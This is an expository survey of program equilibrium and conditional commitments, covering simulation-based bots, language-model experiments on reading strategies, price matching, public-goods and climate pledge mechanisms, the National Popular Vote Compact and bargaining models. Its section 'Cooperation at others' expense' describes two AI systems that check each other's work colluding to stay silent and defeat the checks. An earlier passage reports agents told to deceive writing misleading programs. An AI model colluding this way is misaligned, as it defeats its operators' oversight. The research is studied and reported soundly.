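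Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) avoids the endless chain of simulations by randomly ending it. With probability e, his program cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If two copies meet, each run has a probability e of ending the chain, so with e = 0.1 the chain has ten runs on average. The last run cooperates, the one before it copies that, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 3 each, even if the comments in their code differ.

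Now suppose one player always defects. The copying program cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies the defection, so the defector's average payoff is

5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

This is less than 3 whenever e is below one half. With e = 0.1 it is only 1.4.

A player could also defect only some of the time. If his program cooperates with probability c, the copying program cooperates with probability q = e + (1 − e)c, and his average payoff is 1 − c + q(4 − c). With e = 0.4, always defecting gives him 2.6, but cooperating five times out of six gives him about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 he would get by always cooperating. No such deviation is profitable if e is at most one third, so the equilibrium in this dilemma requires this lower limit. Reducing e further doesn't change what the players get from cooperating but makes the simulations longer.

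Oesterheld's program resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that copies the other player's previous move. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round. The same method can turn other strategies for repeated games into programs.

Oesterheld's program doesn't generally extend to three or more players, and even with two it sustains only some of the outcomes that exact copies can. In *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* (2025), Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised a more general version and proved a folk theorem for it when all the programs have access to the same random numbers. Without shared random numbers, their programs still sustain more outcomes than Oesterheld's, but no simulation-based program can match Tennenholtz's full theorem.

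The unequal agreement in the dilemma suggests why shared randomness helps. Row's program is supposed to defect two thirds of the time. If Column's program runs Row's program once and the result is defection, that doesn't show whether Row's program is following the agreement or always defects. If the agreement ties each action to a random number that both programs can read, one run is enough to check whether Row's program took the agreed action.

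### Defection remains stable

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it was with pledges, because reading a program that always defects doesn't change what it does. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the base game in which neither player randomises is also a program equilibrium.

They also asked which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the two unconditional ones, and a dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 3 and cooperating alone −1. The game between these programs has 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which the others can be built, and they fall into three groups:

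| | Probability that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | 1 | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| **Full defection** | 0 | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, where both players choose it with a probability of at least one ninth.

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, usually with DupocBot alongside unconditional cooperators and a program like tit-for-tat. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. The populations started with a random mixture of all the programs, so there were always conditional cooperators for other programs to meet. The simulations therefore don't show whether players who all submit unconditional defectors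 would ever switch to other programs.

### When programs see only part of the code

So far each program has had the other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only a list of the programs the other might be, with a probability for each. They first point out that this information is useless if a player can always replace his program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whichever action he prefers. The other program then can't respond to the change, so only the equilibria of the base game remain.

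The experiments measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about the other program that was removed by the information it received. A program cooperated if, given this information, the other program was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

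The transparency threshold depended on the required probability and on the kind of information. With a required probability of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough when the information was about how the programs behaved, and 0.07 was enough when it was about how similar their code was. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. These numbers are specific to this library of eight programs, and some of them also assume an answer to an unsolved question about how long a proof must be to show that another search fails. If that assumption is wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

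### Can language models read strategies?

A language model can predict what a program will do from its code, without running it or formally proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this on 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a program's code and asked whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with informative class names and comments removed from the code, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models that answered without reasoning step by step did much worse. Mistral Small was right 40% of the time on the original programs, compared with 80% when it reasoned first. Programs that randomised were harder to predict.

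An accuracy of 88% is high for a prediction task, but proof-based programs never mistake a defector for a cooperator. According to the calculation in the first section, cooperation can survive some mistakes, as long as defectors are mistaken for cooperators less than half the time. These models would probably catch enough ordinary defectors to meet this condition, but the test programs were not written to deceive them.

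In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi-K2 played matches of ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of either the standard dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. Each player has a colour and loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that colour. Each agent could read the other's previous program before writing its next one.

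Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each agent one of three aims: to maximise its own payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation (the cooperative type), or to do so using deception where it helped (the deceptive type). All three types did best against cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. Only the deceptive agents often wrote programs designed to mislead, and these agents did not substantially outperform their opponents.

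The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate which types would spread. In the repeated dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. After the first stage, the programs examined each other's code much less and relied more on the history of play. In the dilemma, they became simpler over time and often ended up as versions of tit-for-tat, which can sustain cooperation between players who never see each other's code. A single round of the dilemma at each stage would have been a cleaner test of program equilibrium.

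Other experiments with learning agents leave a similar gap. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models repeatedly rewrite their programs in response to the other player's code. The method worked in several coordination games and a foraging task. But in such games, the players mainly need to find an arrangement that suits them both, and they have little reason to abandon it.

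### Strategies in plain language

In Glass, players submit strategies in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player reads the other's strategy, then either shares a sum of money equally or takes all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both strategies and decides which choice the first player's strategy requires. Each pair plays twice, switching roles for the second round.

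Mirror, which shares with any strategy that would share with it, scored highest of the nine strategies in the first tournament. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last. Glass chose the strategies himself, and the game is fairly favorable to cooperators because a player gains about five times as much from being shared with as it loses by sharing.

When Mirror meets itself, its text is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Two matchers had the same problem in the first section. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but the outcome for Mirror depends on how the language model interprets the text, and here the result was sharing. The language model can also recognise the same strategy in different words, which an exact-match program can't do. However, it may misread a strategy, and another model might resolve the ambiguity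 differently.

### Language models and other commitments

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related form of conditional commitment and leaves code reading to future work. In its experiments, each language model proposes a mediator, a published rule for playing on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. The rule may depend on who else delegates. The models vote on the proposals, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator or act for itself. A mediator that cooperates if both players delegate, and defects if only one does, produces the same result as a pair of pledges.

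They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They told each model to maximise its own points. The table gives the average gain over mutual defection, as a share of the gain from full cooperation, first with all models equally common and then after simulated selection in favour of those that scored well:

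| | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repeated play** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract for payments** | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each of the three mechanisms can sustain full cooperation but also leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium. The differences in the first column therefore reflect how well the models used the mechanisms. In the prisoner's dilemma and one other game, 80 to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, still often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but randomised anyway to remain unpredictable.

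These results make it plausible that capable models could also use programs that read each other's code, since the models understood why a conditional rule made cooperation worthwhile. But a mediator is easier to rely on than another player's program, because everyone sees the same short rule and the experimenters carry it out.

### Cooperation at others' expense

Programs that can read each other's code may use that ability against a third party. Suppose an operator has two AI systems check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's faults. Each gains by reporting, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which staying silent is cooperating, so programs like DupocBot could both stay silent and defeat the purpose of the checks. Duclaux and colleagues, who have this kind of collusion in mind, find that greater transparency leads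 to more cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may cooperate at the expense of people whose interests they ignore.

An operator could respond by limiting what the systems learn about each other. If each system could start reporting without the other detecting the change in its program, silence would no longer be stable. But this restriction would also prevent the systems from making commitments the operator would welcome.

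Code reading can also hurt one of the players. PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator, getting 5 and leaving the cooperator with 0, which it could not safely do without knowing what program the other player had submitted. A program equilibrium can also give one player a low payoff, as in the agreement that leaves Column with 1.

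## Conditional pledges in markets, public goods and law

Long before programs could read each other's code, shops made commitments that depended on their rivals' commitments. The most familiar is a promise to match any competitor's lower price. This promise can let shops cooperate at their customers' expense by charging more, although customers tend to see it as a sign of intense competition.

### Matching a rival's price

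Suppose two shops sell an identical product that costs them nothing. At a price of p, customers buy 1 − p units in total. They all go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. A shop without a rival would charge 0.5 and earn 0.25.

Now suppose both shops promise to match the other's posted price. Both then sell at the lower of the two posted prices and share the customers. Posting 0.5 is a best choice for each shop, whatever the other does. If the rival posts less than 0.5, a shop posting 0.5 sells at the rival's price, and undercutting that price would only reduce its profit. If the rival posts 0.5 or more, posting 0.5 sets the price at its most profitable level. When both shops post 0.5, each earns 0.125.

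Steven Salop made this argument in a 1986 essay on practices that help sellers coordinate, and Ehud Kalai and Mark Satterthwaite formalized it the same year. A price cut is normally profitable because rivals take time to respond. A promise to match rivals' prices removes that delay, and customers enforce the promise by looking for lower prices elsewhere and claiming the difference.

Both shops have to make the promise. If only shop 1 does, shop 2 has no reason to undercut it, but shop 1 can still undercut shop 2, and the price falls to zero again:

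| | Shop 2 promises to match | Shop 2 makes no promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop 1 promises to match** | 0.125, 0.125 | 0, 0 |
| **Shop 1 makes no promise** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When both shops have promised to match prices, neither gains by dropping its promise. It is also stable for neither to promise, since one shop's promise changes nothing by itself. Even after both have promised, the price could stay at zero, because neither shop can raise the common price alone. But a shop risks nothing by promising to match and posting 0.5, so this equilibrium is fragile.

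The promises can also fail to keep the price high if customers find it even slightly inconvenient to claim a refund, as Morten Hviid and Greg Shaffer pointed out in 1999. Suppose customers won't take the trouble to claim a refund of less than 0.02. If shop 1 charges 0.5 and shop 2 cuts its price to 0.49, nobody will claim the 0.01 refund from shop 1. The customers will go to shop 2, which earns almost 0.25 instead of 0.125.

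If the promises do work, customers are worse off. Their surplus, which is the value they place on the goods minus what they pay, falls from 0.5 at a price of zero to 0.125 at a price of 0.5. Of the 0.375 that customers lose, the shops receive 0.25. Nobody receives the remaining 0.125, because some customers stop buying a product that they value at more than it costs to supply.

Shops may have other reasons to offer a guarantee. A shop with low costs can use it to advertise its low prices, and any shop can use it to charge less to customers who compare prices than to those who don't. The evidence from real markets is mixed. James Hess and Eitan Gerstner found in 1991 that American supermarkets' prices became more alike and rose slightly after price matching began. Ran Zhuo found in 2017 that Amazon's prices rose by about 6% on products that two large chains had promised to match. But Juan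 Mañez concluded in 2006 that a British supermarket's guarantee mainly served to advertise low prices.

Zhuo's result is closer to the theory, although only one side made promises. In the example above, a one-sided promise achieves nothing because the cheaper shop gets every customer. But Amazon and a chain of large stores differ in more than price, so neither can take the whole market with a small price cut, and a promise by one can be enough to discourage the other from cutting.

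### Contributing if enough others do

In a public goods game, everyone benefits from contributions but would rather others paid. Suppose four neighbours, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, can each contribute 10 towards repairing a shared road. Each contribution gives every neighbour, including the contributor, a benefit of 5.

| Number who contribute | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each of the others |
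|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 0 |
| **1** | −5 | 5 |
| **2** | 0 | 10 |
| **3** | 5 | 15 |
| **4** | 10 | – |

Each of the four neighbours gets 5 more by not contributing, whatever the others do. Each gets 0 if nobody contributes and 10 if everyone does.

Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, let each player submit a message of the form "I will contribute if at least k of us do." The mechanism starts with all players, removes anyone whose k exceeds the number remaining, and repeats this until no one else is removed. A smaller group cannot satisfy a condition that a larger one fails, so no removed player could belong to a group whose conditions all hold. The remaining players are therefore the largest such group, and they must contribute.

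If Ann, Ben and Cara each say 3 and Dan refuses to contribute, the first three pay. If Cara says 4 instead, Dan's refusal makes her drop out, Ann and Ben then drop out too, and nobody pays. The promises of the two matchers in the first section were consistent with both cooperation and defection. When pledges allow more than one outcome in this way, the mechanism chooses the one with the higher contributions.

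Full contribution is an equilibrium if everyone says 4, because if one neighbour refuses, nobody contributes and that neighbour gets 0 instead of 10. But everyone refusing is also an equilibrium. If the other three refuse, Ann can't get any of them to contribute, and she loses 5 if she contributes alone.

She can say 3 at no risk, because if she ends up paying, at least two others pay as well and she gets at least 5. Reischmann and Oechssler call risk-free messages like this unexploitable. They prove that if players meet repeatedly, adjust their messages to do better, and use only unexploitable ones, every stable outcome is efficient.

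The example suggests how groups can move away from zero contributions. Ann changes her message to 3, and then Ben does the same, both without effect. When Cara follows, all three contributions become due and each player gets 5. This process depends on players making offers that do them no harm but bring no immediate reward. In *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, Reischmann (2015) explicitly aims for this kind of good behaviour over time, whereas designers of earlier mechanisms had concentrated on the equilibrium of a single play.

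Dan now gets 15 without paying anything. This outcome is efficient because the others can do better only if Dan pays, which would reduce his payoff to 10. It is also stable, because if Ann insisted on four contributors, she would get 0 instead of 5 until Dan gave in. The mechanism can therefore settle on an outcome with a free rider, even though the total payoff would be higher if everyone contributed.

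Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, extend the scheme to contributions of any size. Each player sends two messages of the form "I am willing to contribute x units if the total is at least y." They prove that outcomes eventually become efficient if players keep to unexploitable messages that improve on their current ones. In their laboratory experiment, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when players had complete information.

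That is a high rate for a public goods game. John Ledyard's 1995 survey found that players making unconditional contributions typically start by giving about half of what they could, then give less with each repetition. But the two figures measure different things, because an efficient outcome may include someone in Dan's position. The experimenters' software also worked out who owed what and collected it. Neighbours with a road to repair would need to pay into a common account first, or give someone the power to collect.

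### Conditional cuts in emissions

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to countries. Each country submits a rule that sets the minimum it will do for each level of effort by the others, and this minimum can never fall when the others do more. The mechanism then finds the largest set of actions that satisfies all the rules and binds each country to at least its part.

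One of their test cases has two countries, A and B, each of which chooses a share m of its emissions to cut. The cut costs the country 0.3m², and both countries gain 0.18 times the sum of the two shares. A country acting alone does best to cut 30%, whatever the other does. Together they do best if each cuts 60%:

| | B cuts 30% | B cuts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts 30%** | 0.081, 0.081 | 0.135, 0.054 |
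| **A cuts 60%** | 0.054, 0.135 | 0.108, 0.108 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country pledges to cut at least 30% in any case, and at least 60% if the other also cuts at least 60%. Both cutting 30% would satisfy the pledges, as would both cutting 60%. Under the mechanism, both cut 60%. If A withdraws its conditional pledge, B cuts only 30% and A's payoff falls from 0.108 to 0.081, so the pledges are stable.

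Unconditional pledges of 30% are also stable, because neither country can change the other's cut by adding a condition to its own pledge. Heitzig and colleagues' efficiency result excludes this case because it covers only strong Nash equilibria, in which no group of players can gain by changing their commitments *together*. The two countries could both gain by adding the offer of 60%, so cuts of 30% are not a strong equilibrium. The result is most useful for countries that can talk before they pledge. Heitzig's earlier work shows that players who can't talk first still reach efficient outcomes in repeated play if they learn in a simple way that protects them from exploitation.

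Simulated players have been less successful at this than the theory suggests. Heitzig and colleagues trained neural networks to make pledges in a simple game of this kind. The networks did significantly better than without negotiation, but they did not reach a strong equilibrium. The researchers suspect the cause was the learning algorithm, which a research competition required them to use. Results from a fuller model of the climate and the economy were mixed, and the researchers chose not to use them as evidence.

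The networks also sometimes cut emissions too much, because the mechanism always picks the largest consistent cuts, even when they result from careless offers. If both countries experiment by adding "80% if you cut 80%", each has to cut 80% and gets 0.096, which is less than 0.108. One remedy the researchers tried was to let players rank their offers, so that an extra offer could lower the result as well as raise it.

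A country would need no treaty to take part. Its parliament could pass a law containing the pledge and binding the country to whatever follows from similar laws elsewhere. In Heitzig and colleagues' example, country A offers to cut 1 gigatonne of carbon for every 2 cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D then each pass a law offering 8 if the world total reaches 30. The total comes to 34, every condition holds, and the cuts become binding at once. (The quantities are only illustrative, since 34 gigatonnes is about three times what the world emits in a year.)

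If D repeals its law, the other three offers add up to 26, which is below 30, so B and C no longer have to cut anything. A then has to match only half of its own cuts, and since zero is the only number equal to half of itself, A cuts nothing either. The same happens if any of the others leaves. None of the four can therefore free-ride, but if one leaves for another reason, such as a change of government, the other three no longer have to cut anything. Heitzig and colleagues recommend smoother rules, under which one country's setback would reduce the others' obligations gradually.

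National courts would have to enforce these laws, perhaps at the request of citizens or campaign groups. Where that is not enough, the countries would need monitoring and sanctions, as they would under any treaty. The simulations assumed full compliance. The scheme also puts countries that already act unconditionally at a disadvantage, because they have less left to offer. In the table, if one country has promised to cut 60% regardless, the other gets a payoff of 0.135 by cutting only 30%.

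### The European Union's offer of 30%

In March 2007, European Union leaders committed the EU to cutting emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately".

The EU repeated the offer around the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference but never judged that others had met the condition, and its 2020 target stayed at 20%. Its emissions still fell further, to about 24% below the 1990 level in 2019 and about 31% below in 2020, when the pandemic reduced economic activity.

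The offer resembled the pledges in the previous example in form but lacked most of the features that made them work. It set no figure for anyone else's cuts, so another government could not calculate how much it had to cut to trigger the EU's larger reduction. The EU itself would judge whether its condition had been met. European law backed the 20% target, while the move to 30% would have required further decisions. The extra ten points would have cut emissions by roughly half a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, about 1% of the world's total, which gave a large country little reason to change its policy. Heitzig and colleagues see a similar weakness in the national pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement, where the few conditions are mostly too vague to have much effect.

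### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement between American states, inspired Heitzig's mechanism. The United States chooses its president through 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 of them to win. Nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate with the most votes in that state, so the winner of the national vote can lose the election, as happened in 2000 and 2016. States that join the compact promise to give all their electors to the winner of the national vote once the member states together have at least 270 electors.

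Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact agree to award their electors to the winner of the national popular vote. According to the text in Every Vote Equal, this rule governs an election only if, on July 20 of that year, the Compact is in force in states that together hold a majority of the electors. The condition depends on which states have passed the law and not on how they vote, so it avoids the circularity of two promises that each wait for the other.

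The threshold protects states that join early. If California alone had followed the rule in 2004, it would have given its electors to George W. Bush, whom its voters had rejected, and received nothing in return. Under the Compact, California continues to award its electors by its own statewide vote until the member states together have enough electors to decide the election.

NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) reports that 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes between them, have joined the Compact. They need 48 more votes. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats will control the governments of five more states that could supply them: Pennsylvania (19 votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). These states would have only 42 votes without Pennsylvania and 46 without Michigan, so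 both must join, along with any two of the other three, by July 20, 2028 for the Compact to govern the next presidential election.

Joining has been easy for states that expected no immediate consequences, but the last few to join would bring the Compact into force. In the road example, the neighbour who completed the group gained from doing so, whereas these five states are all battlegrounds and would lose the advantage of having candidates concentrate their campaigns there. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, once supported the measure but has not commented on it recently. The governor of Pennsylvania and the incoming governor of Nevada have told reporters that they are open to it.

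Some opponents argue that the Compact can't take effect without the consent of Congress, which the Constitution requires for agreements between states. National Popular Vote, the group campaigning for the Compact, replies that choosing electors is a matter for the states alone, and that no court has struck down an interstate agreement for lack of consent. *After Midterm Wins, Democrats Eye Replacing Electoral College With Popular Vote* (Worcester, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche has promised that the Justice Department will challenge the Compact.

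### Can a state withdraw?

Suppose the Compact survives that challenge and Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona and Nevada join, bringing the total to 273. Any member may leave freely before July 20 of an election year. Maine joined in 2024, and a year later its legislature was considering two bills to repeal its membership. Parnell (2025) supported both bills in *Testimony of Sean Parnell*, on behalf of a group that defends the Electoral College. Maine is still a member. But if the total were 273, almost any state that left before the deadline would release all the others, as D's repeal did in the climate example.

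If a state withdraws from the Compact after July 20, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until a president has taken office for the next term. The delay matters because a state is most tempted to leave once it knows, or can guess, that it will have to support the candidate its own voters rejected. If Arizona refused to support that candidate, the national winner would have 262 electors from the other members and would need 8 more from states outside the Compact.

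National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* gives several reasons why a state could not withdraw from the compact after people have voted. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 requires states to appoint electors under laws enacted before election day. The Constitution also forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, and courts treat agreements between states as contracts. In *McComb v. Wambaugh* (1991), for example, a federal appeals court held that a member state could not change the terms of such an agreement on its own.

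The 2022 Act makes it very hard for a state to abandon the Compact after election day, but it doesn't cover the months before. A state that repealed the Compact in September would have changed its law early enough to satisfy the Act. A court would have to enforce the Compact's own withdrawal clause to hold the state to its promise until January.

Critics say no court should do so. *The National Popular Vote Compact Just Signed by Abigail Spanberger*, a newsletter article hostile to the Compact, cites the Supreme Court's statement in *McPherson v. Blacker* (1892) that a legislature's power over electors "can neither be taken away nor abdicated". If so, a legislature can't surrender that power for six months, even by agreement. The article also repeats a point from Hans von Spakovsky, a former member of the Federal Election Commission, that when the Supreme Court upheld an interstate tax agreement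 without congressional consent, the agreement's members were free to leave at any time.

Both sides have a reasonable case, and no court has ruled on this clause. The argument depends on whether a state can bind itself at all. If it cannot, membership is only a declaration of intent, and the pledges are no more stable than those of players who can break them after seeing what the others have done.

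A state might also refuse to comply without repealing its law. The Cato Institute's *National Popular Vote Compact* asks what would happen then, and whether the courts could resolve all the legal questions in the few weeks before the inauguration. The contract argument is weakest here in practice, because a remedy for an ordinary breach of contract can take years, and this one would be needed within weeks. The courts might also stop a state that wanted to keep its promise. Talking Points Memo's *Back To the Electoral College* doubts that the Supreme Court would uphold the law if Wisconsin tried to give its electors to a Democrat after a Republican had won the state.

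Members could also disagree about what their promise requires. No federal body counts the national vote, so each member has to add up the results the states certify. John Koza, the chairman of National Popular Vote, told NPR that this is all members need to do. The Cato Institute points out that states with ranked-choice voting produce several sets of totals, and that nobody can force a state outside the Compact to hold a recount. In a very close election, two members could name different winners, each believing it was keeping its promise.

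## Incompatible demands and the race to commit first

Two bargainers can make incompatible commitments if each binds himself before he knows what the other has done. Two members of the Compact might also come into conflict after a close election, but unlike those states, the bargainers may agree on all the facts.

Suppose Row and Column have 100 to divide. Each locks in a demand of 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what he asked for and any remainder is lost. If they add up to more, both get nothing.

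| | Column locks in 60 | Column locks in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row locks in 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Row locks in 40** | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

A player who locks in a demand for 40 is sure to get 40. Locking in 60 gets him 60 if the other player asks for 40 and nothing otherwise, so it is better on average when the other player's probability of asking for 40 is above two thirds. Suppose each player puts that probability at 70%. Each then expects an average of 42 from demanding 60, so both lock in 60 and both get nothing. Each reasoned correctly from his beliefs, but both did what the other had given only a 30% chance.

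Two demands of 60 are not an equilibrium, since either player would have done better by demanding 40, but learns this too late to change the demand. The stable pairs are the two in which one player gets 60 and the other gets 40, and each player prefers the one that gives him 60. In another equilibrium, each player locks in 60 with probability one third and 40 otherwise. Their demands then conflict one time in nine, and each player averages 40, the same amount he could have guaranteed by demanding 40.

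### Why a condition is not a cure

The obvious repair is to make the demand conditional. Let each player have a third option, a flexible commitment that asks for 40 against a player who has locked in 60, for 60 against one who has locked in 40, and for 50 against another flexible player. This is never worse than locking in 40, so only two options matter:

| | Column locks in 60 | Column is flexible |
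|---|---|---|
| **Row locks in 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Row is flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Two flexible players do well, but either could gain 10 by locking in 60, because the other's commitment would then give way. The condition still makes conflict rarer. Locking in 60 is now the better choice only if the other player is flexible with a probability above 80%, and in the equilibrium where both randomise, they clash one time in 25. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes the same difficulty in its 2026 research agenda. An AI system known to revoke its demand when it meets an incompatible one invites high demands, so it may prefer to keep its own demand unconditional.

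A harsher condition removes the incentive to lock in a high demand. Row can pledge to ask for 50 if Column makes the same pledge, and for 60 otherwise. Column then gets nothing by locking in 60, and two such pledges are stable. But if Column has already locked in 60, the pledge deprives Row of the 40 he could have had. Carrying out the threat hurts both players, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting was already the best reply to a defector. A player may also have to carry it out against someone who meant to cooperate but whose pledge named 55 instead of 50.

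Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, has suggested a compromise in which a player sometimes accepts an excessive demand, but just rarely enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose that when Column has locked in 60, Row accepts 40 eight times out of ten and insists on 50 the other two. Column then averages 48, less than the 50 he would get from an even split, while Row still averages 32. But the players may disagree about what is excessive. If Column sincerely thinks 60 is his fair share and won't ask for less, both get nothing one time in five.

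### Letters that cross

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 swears to pay no more than $16,000. The seller can then only accept or refuse, unless he has already sworn to accept no less than $19,000. If each knows the worst terms the other would accept, whoever swears first can get those terms.

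When the players bargain by letter, an oath binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but it can't deter the other player until it arrives. If both sign incompatible oaths before receiving the other's letter, there is no sale. A player may even gain by being out of reach, because no message can then deter him, and a player who knows this about the other has to hold back to avoid a stalemate.

Real commitments are seldom absolute. The buyer could bet 5,000 dollars with a third party that he will not pay more than 16,000. Buying at 19,000 would then cost him 24,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. But the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Other commitments depend on an audience. Before a wage negotiation, union leaders can raise their members' hopes so high that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less. This tactic needs publicity,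 so two sides who both fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret, as Schelling observed.

### When backing down is costly

Vincent Crawford formalized these ideas in 1982. In his model, two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns how much he would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. Crawford found that every equilibrium carries some risk of conflict when a prohibitive loss is unlikely, although one might expect the risk to arise when commitments are likely to hold.

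A simplified version in Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, helps to explain this. With probability q a player faces a cost so high that he is stuck with his demand, and otherwise he can back down for free. The two players' costs are independent, and both players learn them after making their demands. Suppose q is 0.3 and they plan to ask for 50 each, but Row asks for 99 instead:

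- With probability 0.21, Row is stuck and Column is free. Column accepts 1, and Row gets 99.
- With probability 0.7, Row is free and can fall back on the 50 that Column left him.
- With probability 0.09, both are stuck and get nothing.

Row averages at least 55.8, so the even split is not stable. In any other split, one player gets less than 50 and has even more to gain by demanding nearly everything. This argument holds whenever q is below one half, so every equilibrium then includes conflict. Conflict is also possible at higher values of q. If Column demands all 100, Row gains nothing by demanding less, so it is an equilibrium for both players to demand everything, and conflict then occurs with probability q².

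That result depends on costs being either zero or prohibitive. Dutta also studies costs that can take any value in between and that the players observe with a slight error. A greedier demand then makes the other player more likely to hold out, because he has less to gain by conceding. Conflict never occurs in equilibrium if both players face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution.

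If the players know from the start what backing down would cost each of them, commitment changes their shares without causing conflict. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), each player can revoke his demand at a cost. Under certain assumptions about these costs, the model has a single equilibrium, and a player's share rises with his own marginal cost of revoking. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes efficiency as typical of models in which backing down is a choice and its cost is certain and known.

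Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, explains how the cost of backing down can determine the division. Suppose there is a single round, and backing down costs a player 10 for every unit he concedes. Row asks for 60, and Column asks for 45 instead of the 40 he had planned. The demands overlap by 5, so backing down would cost either player 50. Column would end up with 40 − 50 = −10, so he holds firm. Row would end up with 55 − 50 = 5, which is better than nothing, so he concedes.

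The division of 60 and 40 is therefore unstable at these costs. A similar calculation shows that a division is stable only if each player gets between 47.6 and 52.4. If conceding cost only 1 per unit, any division that gave each player at least a third could be stable. As the costs rise, the range shrinks towards a single division that favours the player with the higher cost.

In Dutta's full model, players who fail to agree make new demands in the next period. In some equilibria, they make extreme demands and soften them over time, which delays agreement. There is no delay if the players always abandon a plan when another equilibrium would be better for both.

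### Commitments that fail by chance

In these models a player chooses whether to back down. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) instead assumes that whether a commitment holds is random, and that attempting one slightly lowers a player's payoff. It finds that conflict can be unavoidable.

Suppose two uncommitted players would split 100 evenly. If Column commits to 50, Row gains nothing by also committing to 50, so he saves the commitment fee. Column then does better to demand everything, because Row is uncommitted. But if Column's commitment might fail, Row should commit to demanding everything too. If Column's commitment fails and Row's holds, Row gets 100 instead of 50. If both hold, Row gets nothing, but Column's demand would have left him with nothing anyway.

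If each commitment holds with probability q below 1, both players commit to incompatible demands. This is the only outcome left after the players repeatedly rule out choices that are worse whatever the other does. Conflict occurs when both commitments hold, which has probability q², or 81% when q is 0.9. If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one player takes everything because the other cannot gain by committing against a demand that is certain to hold. The third has a high probability of conflict.

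Dutta's 2011 paper attributes the difference between its results and those of Ellingsen and Miettinen to their assumption of a fixed probability that a commitment holds. In their model, a demand for everything is as likely to hold as a modest one, so demanding more doesn't make the other player resist more.

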